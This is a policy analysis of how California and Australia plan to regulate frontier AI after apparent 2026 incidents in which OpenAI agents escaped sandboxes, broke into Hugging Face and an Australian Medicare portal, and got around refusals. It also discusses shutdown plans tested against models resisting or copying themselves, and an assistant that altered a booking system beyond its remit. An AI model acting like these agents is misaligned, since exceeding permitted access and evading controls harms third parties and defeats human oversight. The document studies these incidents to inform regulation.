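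The order did not itself require a kill switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

The agency had just 59 days, but it only had to tell Newsom which laws to change. Nobody asked it to establish what had gone wrong at OpenAI. The two research groups that examined the breach had not covered its first weeks in May, so the state was designing a remedy without a full independent account of the failure.

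### The November recommendations

The agency met its deadline with its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom announced on 18 November. The agency had consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who works on AI alignment and regulation. Each recommendation needs a bill to become law.

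The broadest change the agency wants is for the state to set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency that apply from training to release. SB 53 leaves each large frontier developer to write its own framework, so state standards would change the basis of the regime and count as a legislative reset. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) promises standards for "all AI developers". But UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes duties only for major developers of advanced models, which is probably closer to what a bill would contain.

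Licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into tests and assess each large developer continuously. They would have access to its models and send the state their unredacted findings. The podcast host Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the developer would have to prove it was complying. If it could not, a court could forbid further development until it did.

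Verifiers may go easy on the companies that pay them. Rif Saurous of METR, one of the groups that examined the breach, told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, CalMatters reports. The agency would let the state revoke the licence of a verifier that was not independent enough. It also suggests that officials could consider assigning verifiers to companies. Assigning them would work better, because a verifier has much less reason to please a client that cannot replace it. England went further after Grenfell by stopping developers of tall blocks from choosing their own inspectors.

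Developers would have to report most critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and report any loss of control even if nobody was hurt. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that they would have to notify the state of an imminent catastrophic risk within 24 hours. A report written in two days will often be wrong, as early accounts of the July breach were. A short deadline therefore works only if developers must also correct their first reports, and SB 53 makes those corrections optional.

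Every large developer would need an emergency shutdown plan, drawn up with the cloud companies that run its models, for stopping training, disabling agents and cutting off access. Verifiers would test the plan, including whether a model could resist it or copy itself to another server. The state could step in if the developer could not or would not act and there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the model.

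A shutdown order would take effect immediately. The developer could challenge it and ask a judge to suspend it, but would have to obey in the meantime. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, such as disabling a model's agents while leaving its ordinary chatbot running. They would also have to lift the order when the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate. The agency concedes that stopping a model already running on outside servers would be difficult, so the power is weakest against models whose weights anyone can download.

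In his order, Newsom had not asked about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input. The agency recommends that companies report quarterly how they divide their computing power, including the share they use for AI that does AI research. The state could cap that share if the risk became unacceptable.

Suppose a company uses 60,000 of its 200,000 chips, or 30%, for automated research. A cap of 20% would force it to move 20,000 chips to other work. But if it relabelled 30,000 of the research chips as "product testing", it could report a share of 15% without changing how it used them. And if it obeyed the cap but doubled its total to 400,000 chips, it could use 80,000 for automated research, more than before the cap. A bill would need a strict definition of AI research, and probably a limit on the amount of computing as well as the share.

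SB 53 protects employees who act as whistleblowers, and the last main recommendation would extend that protection to contractors and former employees. Companies often use contractors to test models, and people who have resigned may be freer to talk. This is an inexpensive way to learn about incidents that a company has noticed and kept quiet about.

### Events that anyone can recognise

A wider definition helps only if companies accept that an incident fits it. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI reported the July breach to the EU's AI Office but did not report the earlier attack on RubyGems, partly because the EU's reporting duty is vaguely worded. The institute has proposed amendments to SB 53 that would leave less room for interpretation.

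Its main proposal is to require developers to report specific observable events, whether or not anyone was harmed: a model getting around its controls, an autonomous cyberattack by a model, unauthorised access to unreleased weights, or damage to critical infrastructure. Two honest engineers would probably agree on whether an agent had left its sandbox, even if they disagreed about whether catastrophic risk had materially increased.

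The institute would also attach the reporting duty to the developer instead of the model, so a frontier developer would report incidents involving any of its general-purpose models, including those still in training. It notes that the prototype behind most of the breach probably passed SB 53's computing threshold, but no public data confirm this. The stronger reason for the change is that training methods keep improving, so a model below the threshold may soon be more capable than today's best.

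Developers would also report near misses and anything else they believed was important for public safety. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, likewise define an incident as an event that caused or could have caused harm. The Office of Emergency Services could add new categories by regulation, without new legislation.

| Gap in SB 53 | November report | Institute for Law & AI |
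|---|---|---|
| Most incidents count only if someone is hurt | Closed for any loss of control | Closed for a list of events, plus near misses |
| The developer judges whether catastrophic risk has increased | Depends on how a bill defines loss of control | Closed for the listed events |
| The developer may not notice an incident | Partly closed by continuous outside assessment | Partly closed by a duty to have reasonable detection procedures |
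| The state cannot investigate | Partly closed: verifiers get access, and officials investigate after a shutdown order | Closed: officials could demand records and testimony and examine systems |
| The developer decides how thoroughly to assess internal risks | Closed if the standards are specific | Partly closed by quarterly reports on each kind of catastrophic risk |

The two sets of proposals complement each other, since the institute's list would give the state better information and the agency's standards and verifiers would give it more ways to act on it. But a wider definition and a faster deadline would not necessarily get a warning to the victim. The institute complains that SB 53 does not let officials share incident reports with other developers exposed to the same failure, and the volunteers who run RubyGems needed a warning at least as much as those developers.

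### The July breach under the proposed rules

The agency's reporting rule passes the first half of the repeat test. Under the new rule, OpenAI's loss of control of its agents would be reportable even without an injury. If the rule had been in force, OpenAI would have had to report the first escapes by about 28 May, six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. A second report, on the agents' takeover of an internal service, would have been due on 7 July, the day OpenAI restarted the hacking tests.

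It is harder to judge whether a report would have changed anything. OpenAI already had the information and misread it, and officials with less technical knowledge might have done the same. The power to order a shutdown would probably not have helped. OpenAI was not refusing to act on the failures it knew about, and Hugging Face had ended the attack before OpenAI learned of it.

The standards and verifiers offer a better chance. A standard could require a developer to show that its sandbox is secure before it tests a model's hacking ability with the safety filters off. A verifier on site in early July could have asked why OpenAI was restarting the tests two days after a serious failure. The verifier might well have missed the flaw that let the agents escape, as OpenAI did, but would not have needed to find it to insist on a longer pause. The recommendations have a reasonable chance of passing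 the second half of the test, though much depends on standards that nobody has written.

The RubyGems attack is a harder case, because OpenAI may not have noticed it in May. Only the institute's duty to maintain reasonable detection procedures addresses this directly, since it would let the state penalise a company for failing to look for such attacks.

The cap on automated research would have made no difference in July, because the agents were taking a hacking test. It addresses a different danger, which the breach made easier to discuss.

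### Harms outside the report

The report covers only catastrophic risk. CalMatters notes that it leaves out discrimination by automated systems, job losses, and children's safety and mental health. The report's co-authors reply that the state will find it easier to have models evaluated for other harms once it has qualified auditors testing for catastrophes.

This is partly right. Licences, rights of access and rules on conflicts of interest could serve for any kind of audit, but the tests would be of little use elsewhere, because testing whether a model can break into a server doesn't measure whether a hiring program rejects older applicants. The duties would also fall on the developer of the underlying model, while the deployer holds much of the evidence of discrimination. California has separate laws on some of these harms, including the 2026 acts on children and chatbots, so the report's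 narrow scope matters less than it would in a state without them.

The Hugging Face breach was not a catastrophe, so a bill that limited every new duty to events that could kill dozens of people could repeat SB 53's mistake. The recommendation to report any loss of control avoids this, but a legislator who wanted to shorten the bill could easily remove it.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit does not depend on whether the breach was a critical safety incident. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes the legal theories as that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bars unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms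 or endangers a considerable number of people at once.

The first theory rests partly on OpenAI's promises. Bonta alleges that the company assured the public its safeguards were strong while knowing they could not contain the models it was building, and that it ignored clear signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint, which calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. The nuisance theory looks harder to prove, because the state has to show a danger to the public at large from a break-in that mainly affected one company. To show that danger, Bonta argues that a future incident could put critical infrastructure at risk.

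According to the suit, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta says the company then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages.

If the figure of 80 is accurate, it weakens the argument that a wider reporting duty would overwhelm the state. Even if all 80 incidents had happened within six months, OpenAI would have had to file only about three reports a week. Near misses and reports from other developers could raise the total, but an office with a few specialists could read that many.

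OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. A spokesperson said that the company had published a technical report and an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. The objection to being singled out is partly fair, since Anthropic and Meta also disclosed escapes by their models. But it does not help OpenAI on foreseeability, because if every laboratory knew that models might escape, OpenAI had more reason to expect it.

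The state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. Counting violations another way, such as by the number of people a company misled, could produce a far larger total. Bonta also wants OpenAI to repay money that others lost and, the Associated Press reports, to give up any profits from the risky practices and change how it works.

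A lawsuit can address past conduct, which a new statute normally cannot, because legislatures seldom punish conduct that was lawful at the time. If OpenAI keeps resisting, a judge can also order it to produce documents and make its employees testify. The Office of Emergency Services has neither power. Bonta also did not have to wait for a bill. In August he could have just asked OpenAI for information, as a group of 15 states did, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

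But a judgment would bind only OpenAI, perhaps years from now, and a settlement might leave the legal questions unanswered. The dispute over the subpoenas also points to a risk in the institute's proposal, since a power to demand records does little unless the office has the lawyers and money to enforce it.

### Too much or too little

Industry groups raised their main objections while SB 53 was still a bill. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association called it overly prescriptive and burdensome, and said it lacked measurable standards. State-set standards would supply the missing measures but make the law more prescriptive and burdensome. Each standard should address Lekas's concern about burden, since a rule that specifies one kind of sandbox could be out of date within a year. A rule that requires proof of containment but lets the developer choose the method would last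 longer.

The leading companies have been more welcoming this time. Wiblin reports that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for outside evaluators inside every frontier company. Anthropic's Tino Cuéllar said the company was encouraged by the report's attention to independent evaluation. Cuéllar co-led the expert group that Newsom set up after the 2024 veto, whose work TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* describes. Because no one has written a bill yet, this general support commits the companies to little, and they may still fight over the details.

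Some of them may go to court. Wiblin expects claims that the rules violate free speech, regulate conduct outside California, or let officials shut down a business without due process. The last claim looks the weakest if the bill still requires prompt court review and the least restrictive measure. The free speech claim is a more serious threat to the reporting duties, because American courts sometimes strike down laws that force companies to make statements. A duty to list only observable events should be easier to defend than a duty to publish opinions about risk.

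The sharpest disagreement is over the cap. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing automated research would do more good than harm, and worry that governments would do it badly. They would start with transparency and decide in advance what level of danger should trigger limits. The agency's plan is similar, since it begins with quarterly reports and keeps the cap in reserve.

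The campaign behind AI Special Session's *Newsom* wants a cap immediately, because the danger may become clear too late for a government to respond. Wiblin thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin as early as the summer of 2027. If that is right, the state might act too late if it has to collect several quarterly reports before it can impose a cap. But nobody yet knows what share of computing power would be dangerous, so any number chosen now would be little better than a guess. A sensible compromise would be to start the reports at once and write the trigger for the cap into the law.

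A shortage of staff could limit the plan more than any of these arguments, because there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every large developer in depth. England's building safety regulator is an example of the problems that can follow when a legislature makes approval compulsory before there are enough people to grant it.

### A bill before January

Newsom, who leaves office in January, said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, which would leave a little over two weeks for debate. Newsom could call a special session, but he told reporters "I need a partner", and Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026) reported that legislative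 leaders had made no public commitment.

His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Becerra also supports standards and independent verification, but Wiblin noticed that he did not mention the cap on automated research.

When a new law takes effect depends as much on the legislative procedure as on who is governor. A law passed in an ordinary session in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, almost 18 months after the breach. An urgency law would take effect on signature but needs two-thirds of both houses. Democrats hold that many seats, but a few doubtful members could demand a weaker bill in return for their votes. A special session needs only a simple majority, and its laws take effect about three months after it ends.

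## The Medicare portal breach and Australia's planned AI regulator

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website about three weeks before other OpenAI agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The site provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The fullest account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

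OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It was an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It turned to the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in California. It found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page without an account or password.

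OpenAI said the agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or login details, deleted anything, or left a way back in. The finding about patient records is easy to believe because, according to the Greek news site Dnews, the portal held only aggregate figures on subjects such as vaccinations and subsidised medicines.

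Accounts differ on how many other government sites the agent entered. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese named three more systems that the agent might have affected: the institute's, one at Victoria's health department and one at the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. TimesLIVE reports at least four breached sites in all. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports three in all, which is consistent with Albanese's list if the attempt on the institute failed.

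### How long the news took

| Date in Australia | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach after reviewing old test and training runs | 54 |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and does not mention it | 74 |
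| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the weakness exists | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces it | 97 |
| 10 November | The government accepts all 18 recommendations of a rapid review | 144 |

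OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It took up to 54 days to notice the breach and then another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. It emailed an address where the public can report security flaws and mentioned a "security vulnerability". Staff checked that inbox only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), so nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours.

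The government needed another eight days to get the news to the prime minister's office. The delay did no known harm, because the agent had left long before. But Tony Burke, the minister for cyber security, said in November that attackers now exploit a newly found weakness within about 10 hours, as HeadTopics reports. An email warning of an attack in progress would have gone unread for more than three times that long.

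### Why no prosecution followed

On 25 September the government announced a task force to find out, among other things, whether OpenAI had broken the law. In early November the Australian Federal Police said they had not opened an investigation because they had "not received a formal report of crime", according to Information Age. That reason is odd, because the government was the victim and could have made a report itself. HeadTopics gives a more basic reason, that the agent had broken no current law.

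No court has tested that view. Under Australia's Criminal Code, accessing restricted data is an offence only if the person intends the access and knows that it is unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the access. The code lets a court attribute intention to a company whose culture tolerated an offence, but a human employee, officer or agent must first have committed the physical act. It is unclear whether launching an AI agent that later breaks into something would count as that act. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Reuters that "we would prosecute humans who did such hacking".

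### A bill that already existed

The Australian government was already planning an AI law when the breach became public, and had changed its position more than once. In 2024 a Senate committee called for a law that treated general-purpose models as high-risk, according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*. Ed Husic, then industry minister, proposed ten mandatory "guardrails". Johnson (2025) reported in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* that the government dropped them in December 2025.

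The new National AI Plan relied on existing laws, with targeted additions such as the age rules for chatbots that began in March 2026. The plan also created an AI Safety Institute to test models and advise regulators, but gave it no legal powers.

Some experts had already warned about the gap that the Medicare breach exposed. Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) describes a survey of 64 specialists, 80% of whom considered the government's measures inadequate against unauthorised actions by AI agents. The group campaigns for regulation, so the figure may overstate how widely experts shared this view. In IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, compared the plan to regulating drones with road rules. In the same article, Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor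 at Macquarie University, welcomed the plan because the government would look for gaps in the law before filling them. That approach can work well for familiar risks, but it did not close this gap before the breach.

The government changed course again in July 2026. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced national AI standards, to become law early in 2027, and a new Office of AI to implement them. At the time, the government did not know about the breach, and OpenAI had apparently not noticed it. The plan mostly covered data centres' use of power and water and the rights of artists whose work trains AI models. A list of consumer safety priorities followed later that month. According to Fraser, a technology law researcher, it covers online harms, privacy, workplaces, unfair pricing and the government's own automated decisions.

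The breach therefore did not cause the decision to legislate or speed up the bill. In July the government expected to legislate early in 2027, and in November it said only that it would introduce the bill in 2027. But the bill's content did change. In *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026), Walayat Hussain of the Australian Catholic University told The Straits Times that nothing in the standards yet dealt with an overseas company's agent getting into a government system. By November the government had promised duties for the companies that build such agents. Thalidomide similarly changed the content of Senator Kefauver's bill about drug prices.

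Even the new content may not all be due to the Medicare breach. The Hugging Face breach had been public since July, and a parliamentary committee was already examining AI, including cyber security. In September, Google admitted that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems without permission during a safety test in May. Ministers might well have added some duties for AI developers anyway, but the Medicare breach made those duties much harder to leave out.

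### What companies would have to do

Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the November announcement, lists six duties. Frontier AI companies would have to:

- keep their models secure throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- let independent evaluators examine their models
- tell the government about incidents "rapidly"
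- publish a safety and security framework
- keep up with the standards as these change

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". This would be a legislative reset, because the earlier plan had no general AI duties. But the government has not yet defined a frontier company, a reportable incident or "rapidly", or set the size of the penalties. It promised more detail by the end of 2026 and had not published the standards by early December.

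Hussain suggests a deadline of 72 hours for reporting unauthorised access to government systems. If that deadline had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days before it did, and Services Australia could have fixed the portal almost four weeks sooner. The rule would have covered the breach but not prevented it, because the agent had finished in June, and it would not have made OpenAI notice any faster. Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again* points out a related weakness: the company decides the date from which such a deadline runs. Hussain also suggests that companies keep logs of what their agents access and produce them on request, which would help regulators check that date.

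Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. In its final report, published about three weeks after the government's announcement, the parliamentary committee proposed that regulators be barred from using the information in a required report to penalise the company, but still be able to investigate independently and impose penalties based on other evidence (Piper Alderman, *Australia’s AI Inquiry*, 2026). The rapid review recommended that the government explore similar protections, including for near misses.

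Such protection would make enforcement harder. The government had not detected the Medicare breach, and OpenAI's email gave it a case to investigate, so a regulator barred from relying on that email might have struggled to prove anything. Still, a government that cannot detect these attacks needs companies to report them, and some leniency is reasonable in exchange. Limiting the protection to reports made on time would exclude a company that waited 29 days.

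OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, according to The Standard. They acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary. This support is useful, but reporting is probably the easiest of the six duties for them to accept. Independent evaluation would be more intrusive, because the committee wants evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access" to their systems.

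Rebecca Johnson argues that evaluators should examine how an agent completes a task as well as whether it succeeds. The Medicare case supports her argument, because a test that checked only the final answer about medical spending could have given the agent full marks even though it broke in to get the data.

Evaluators also cost money. Alastair MacGibbon, a former cyber security adviser to the prime minister, wants the government to spend much more on the AI Safety Institute. The institute has received A$30 million over four years, while its British equivalent gets about A$120 million a year, according to The Straits Times. That is roughly 16 times as much per year. The Australian institute could manage with less if it shared the work with institutes abroad, but it would still need people who could understand the results. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers,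 asked "Where are those people?" in response to the November plan.

### An offence of failing to prevent harm

The rapid review also suggested a new crime, which a company would commit if an AI model it was responsible for developing engaged in harmful conduct and the company had failed to take "reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors would no longer have to show that anyone at the company intended a break-in. The government has agreed only to consider the offence, which could not apply to what happened in June unless parliament made it retrospective.

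If the offence had been in force, prosecutors could easily have shown that OpenAI developed the model, but harm would have been more difficult to prove. Albanese said in September that there was "no evidence there's any harm been caused here", and in November he called the direct implications minor. If the offence required damage or injury, the breach would probably fall outside it, just as the Hugging Face breach fell outside most of California's SB 53. If the offence covered any act that would be a crime if a person did it deliberately, breaking into the server should be enough. The second version is better because a company's guilt would not depend on whether its agent happened to find statistics or patient records.

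A trial would then depend on whether OpenAI had taken reasonable steps. The prosecution could say that the company let an agent run on live websites without its usual safeguards, and that by late May one of its teams had seen other agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI could answer that it had set a harmless research task rather than a hacking test, and had no reason to expect a break-in. The court would probably consider whether a simple precaution was available. Albanese said the agent was told "no" and found a way around the barriers. Software that paused an agent after repeated refusals might have been enough.

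The outcome could also depend on who has the burden of proof. Under Australia's 2024 offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery, the company must show that it had adequate procedures. The review's wording leaves open whether the same would apply to AI. OpenAI holds most of the evidence about its precautions, outside Australia, so an offence that left the whole burden on Australian prosecutors would be very hard to use.

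If harm is defined broadly, the offence would pass the first half of the repeat test and have some chance of passing the second. A company that risked prosecution wherever its agents broke into a website would have a strong reason to keep its least restricted agents off the open internet. The offence would not address late reporting, which needs its own penalty.

### Companies that "wish to operate in Australia"

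The ministers' joint statement, quoted by iTnews, applies the new protections to all frontier AI companies "that wish to operate in Australia". This includes OpenAI, which has Australian customers and is helping to develop a large data centre in Sydney. But the agent in the Medicare breach was internal, so the bill would need to cover everything a company develops, not only the products it offers to Australians.

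A developer with no Australian business would fall outside that wording, although its agents could reach an Australian website just as easily. It also would not fear losing access to the Australian market. A criminal offence could formally apply to it, but enforcing a judgment abroad would require another government's help. The Trump administration has already objected to several Australian laws on technology companies.

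Inspecting companies abroad raises a similar problem. The committee suggests that laboratories training models overseas could meet the evaluation requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. This is practical because Australia cannot realistically station officials in every overseas laboratory, but it works only if the other institutes have enough access themselves.

Openly released models are even harder to regulate. A developer that publishes a model's weights may have no Australian office or customers, and it could not report most incidents because it cannot see what people do with their copies. In the 2025 survey, 86% of the experts considered existing measures inadequate against misuse of these models, a larger share than for unauthorised actions by agents. None of the six duties clearly addresses such misuse.

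The duties are also not aimed at businesses that only use AI agents. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, discussed an AI assistant that someone had used to book gym classes. It changed the booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The harm to that customer was minor, but a similar assistant could do the same to someone waiting for a medical appointment. The developer of the underlying model might have to report the incident, if it learned of it. A clinic that gave the assistant too much access would have no new duty, and the proposed offence covers only companies responsible for developing the model. The committee wants someone to be accountable when agents do work that people would otherwise do, but the government has not yet proposed a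 rule for this.

### The government's own old systems

The November plan places duties on AI companies, but the agent got in through a weakness in a government server. iTnews describes the portal as an older one. *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* (iTnews) reported that the Department of Home Affairs told agencies in May, weeks before the breach, to fix long-neglected security basics. *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks* (Digital Watch) lists replacing or isolating outdated technology among the accompanying advice. Agencies could not have replaced old systems across the whole government in a few weeks, but they might have had time to take a poorly protected portal offline.

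Home Affairs has ordered a stocktake of government systems, due by March 2027, to find weaknesses that AI agents could exploit. This addresses the cause of the breach more directly than a new regulator would, because it would also help against criminals and against agents from companies that no Australian law can reach. But agencies will need money and deadlines to fix the weaknesses it finds. Hussain also recommends that AI agents and human experts regularly stage attacks on the government's own systems, and that technology companies have a dedicated contact for reporting a breach. The dedicated contact would cost very little and could have saved most of the 36 hours that OpenAI's email went unread.

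The government has published the rapid review's 18 recommendations but not the full report, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of weak systems would help attackers. Marles said the report showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place". But Albanese had promised in September that the investigation would examine why government systems failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A short public explanation of that failure would not have to reveal any unfixed weakness, and other agencies with old portals could learn from it.

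## Who the rewritten rules leave out

On the night of 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air passenger plane approaching Buffalo, New York, slowed too much, and its control column began to shake to warn the pilots that the wings were about to stall, or lose much of their lift. The captain should have lowered the nose, but he pulled back, and the plane fell onto a house. The crash killed all 49 people on board and one person on the ground.

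The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, named the captain's reaction as the probable cause. According to its report, *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), he had failed three official flight tests before Colgan hired him and had told the company about only one. The first officer had travelled overnight from Seattle to start work, and both pilots had rested in an airport crew room that was unsuitable for sleep. The board thought fatigue had probably impaired them but could not determine how much it contributed to the crash.

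### Flight hours and rest

Congress responded in August 2010 with a law requiring every airline pilot to hold the certificate that captains already needed, which normally takes at least 1,500 hours of flying. Both pilots in the crash had more hours than that. The captain had 3,379 and the first officer had 2,244, though she would still have needed to get the certificate.

The minimum would have mattered more when Colgan hired the captain with 618 hours and the first officer with 1,470. He would have had to fly another 882 hours elsewhere first, and she only 30. Those hours might have taught them little about flying an airliner in trouble. Minutes before the crash, the first officer told the captain that she had flown about 1,600 hours around Phoenix, Arizona, and had never seen icing conditions before she joined the company. Ice did not bring the plane down, but her remark shows that total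 hours can be a poor measure of a pilot's experience.

The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), could not find a safety benefit either. Its *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) puts the cost of the certificate requirement at $6.4 billion and lists "No Identifiable Accident Benefits". The agency cut $2.3 billion from this cost by accepting fewer hours from military pilots and graduates of aviation courses. It also added classroom and simulator training, including on stalls, and required first officers to qualify on the type of aircraft they fly. These additions would cost $313 million and bring benefits of $577 million. The hours requirement fails the repeat test, though the stall training at least addresses the captain's mistake.

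The same law required the FAA to limit pilots' working hours. In September 2010 the agency proposed one set of limits for passenger and cargo airlines, because it considered the causes of fatigue "universal". The final version, the FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012), made the limits optional for cargo airlines.

Passenger crews now get ten hours of rest between duty periods, and their maximum working day depends on when it starts and how many flights it includes. A cargo crew without relief pilots can still be on duty for 16 hours, day or night. The FAA called that limit "almost always unsafe for passenger operations". It cited a study in which duty periods of 13 hours or more were over five times as common among pilots who had accidents as among pilots in general.

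The agency excluded cargo because of the cost. It estimated that the limits would cost cargo airlines $306 million over ten years, and that preventing one fatal cargo crash would be worth between $20.35 million and $32.55 million, depending on the size of the crew. The limits would have had to prevent roughly 9 to 15 crashes to cover their cost. For passenger airlines, the agency estimated a cost of $390 million and benefits of $376 million in its main estimate and $716 million in its high one. The FAA relied on benefits it could not price to make up the small shortfall in the main estimate.

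The agency later found errors in its cargo figures. The corrected analysis, the FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2014), raised the estimated cost to $452 million and put the benefits at between $3 million and $10 million. Even if the benefits reached $10 million, the limits would cost about $45 for every dollar of benefit.

So the same law led to a multibillion-dollar requirement with no identifiable safety benefit and to the exclusion of cargo crews from the rest limits because of the cost. Congress wrote the 1,500-hour requirement into the statute, so it applied regardless of cost. It left the details of the rest limits to the FAA, which has to weigh costs and benefits under presidential orders.

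### The UPS crash and the pilots' lawsuit

Just before 5 a.m. on 14 August 2013, a UPS cargo plane from Louisville crashed short of the runway at Birmingham, Alabama, killing both pilots. The NTSB's *Crash During a Nighttime Nonprecision Instrument Approach to Landing* (2014) found that the first officer was tired from lack of sleep and working at night, and that this probably contributed to several of her errors. The captain may have been tired too.

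The board also found that the cargo crew's schedule would have complied with the passenger limits. Louisville Public Media's *Investigators Cite Pilot Errors in UPS Crash* (2014) reported that investigators concluded stricter rules on hours would not have prevented the accident. The first officer had not slept enough in her time off and did not call in tired, though UPS policy allowed her to. Extending the limits to cargo therefore fails the second half of the repeat test for this crash. The evidence on long duty periods is a better reason to extend them than this crash.

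The Independent Pilots Association, which represents UPS pilots, had challenged the exclusion in court in December 2011. It argued that Congress had told the FAA to follow the science and listed 12 matters to consider, none of them cost. Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Rejects Call to Expand Rest Rule to Cargo Operators* (2012) quotes the union's president, Robert Travis, who did not believe Congress meant to address fatigue "only if the price-is-right". AIN's *Pilots Say Cargo Lobby Influenced FAA Fatigue Rule* (2012) reports that some pilots blamed lobbying by cargo companies, though the FAA's figures could explain the decision without any lobbying.

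The union lost in *Independent Pilots Association v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2016). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit noted that the statute also let the FAA consider "any other matters" it thought appropriate, and held that cost could reasonably be one of them. The court relied on a doctrine that made judges defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024 but left earlier rulings based on it in place.

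Cargo crews were still outside the limits in 2026. Two bills in Congress would include them. One, the *Safe Skies Act of 2026*, went to a House committee in February, and in July Meek (2026), the president of a coalition of pilots' unions, was still asking legislators to advance it. That month the FAA proposed a different change, which would override state and local laws on meal and rest breaks for airline crews (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Proposes Federal Standard for Crew Breaks*).

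### The cases compared

| Rule | Who must comply | Who is protected | Who remains exposed | What excluded them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 US drug law | Drug companies and researchers | Patients taking new drugs | Patients taking older, unproven drugs, some of them for decades | The date a drug went on sale |
| England's Building Safety Act | Owners and developers, mainly of tall blocks | Residents of tall blocks; many leaseholders facing repair bills | Residents of lower blocks; some later buyers | Height; who owned the flat on a fixed date |
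| US bank rules after 2018 | Mainly the largest banks | Their depositors and the wider economy | Customers of a fast-growing bank such as SVB | Size in assets |
| US pilot rest limits | Passenger airlines | Passenger crews and the people they carry | Cargo crews and people on the ground | A cost-benefit test |
| California and New York chatbot laws | Chatbot operators | Mainly children | Many adults in crisis; people whom users harm | Age; the types of harm covered |
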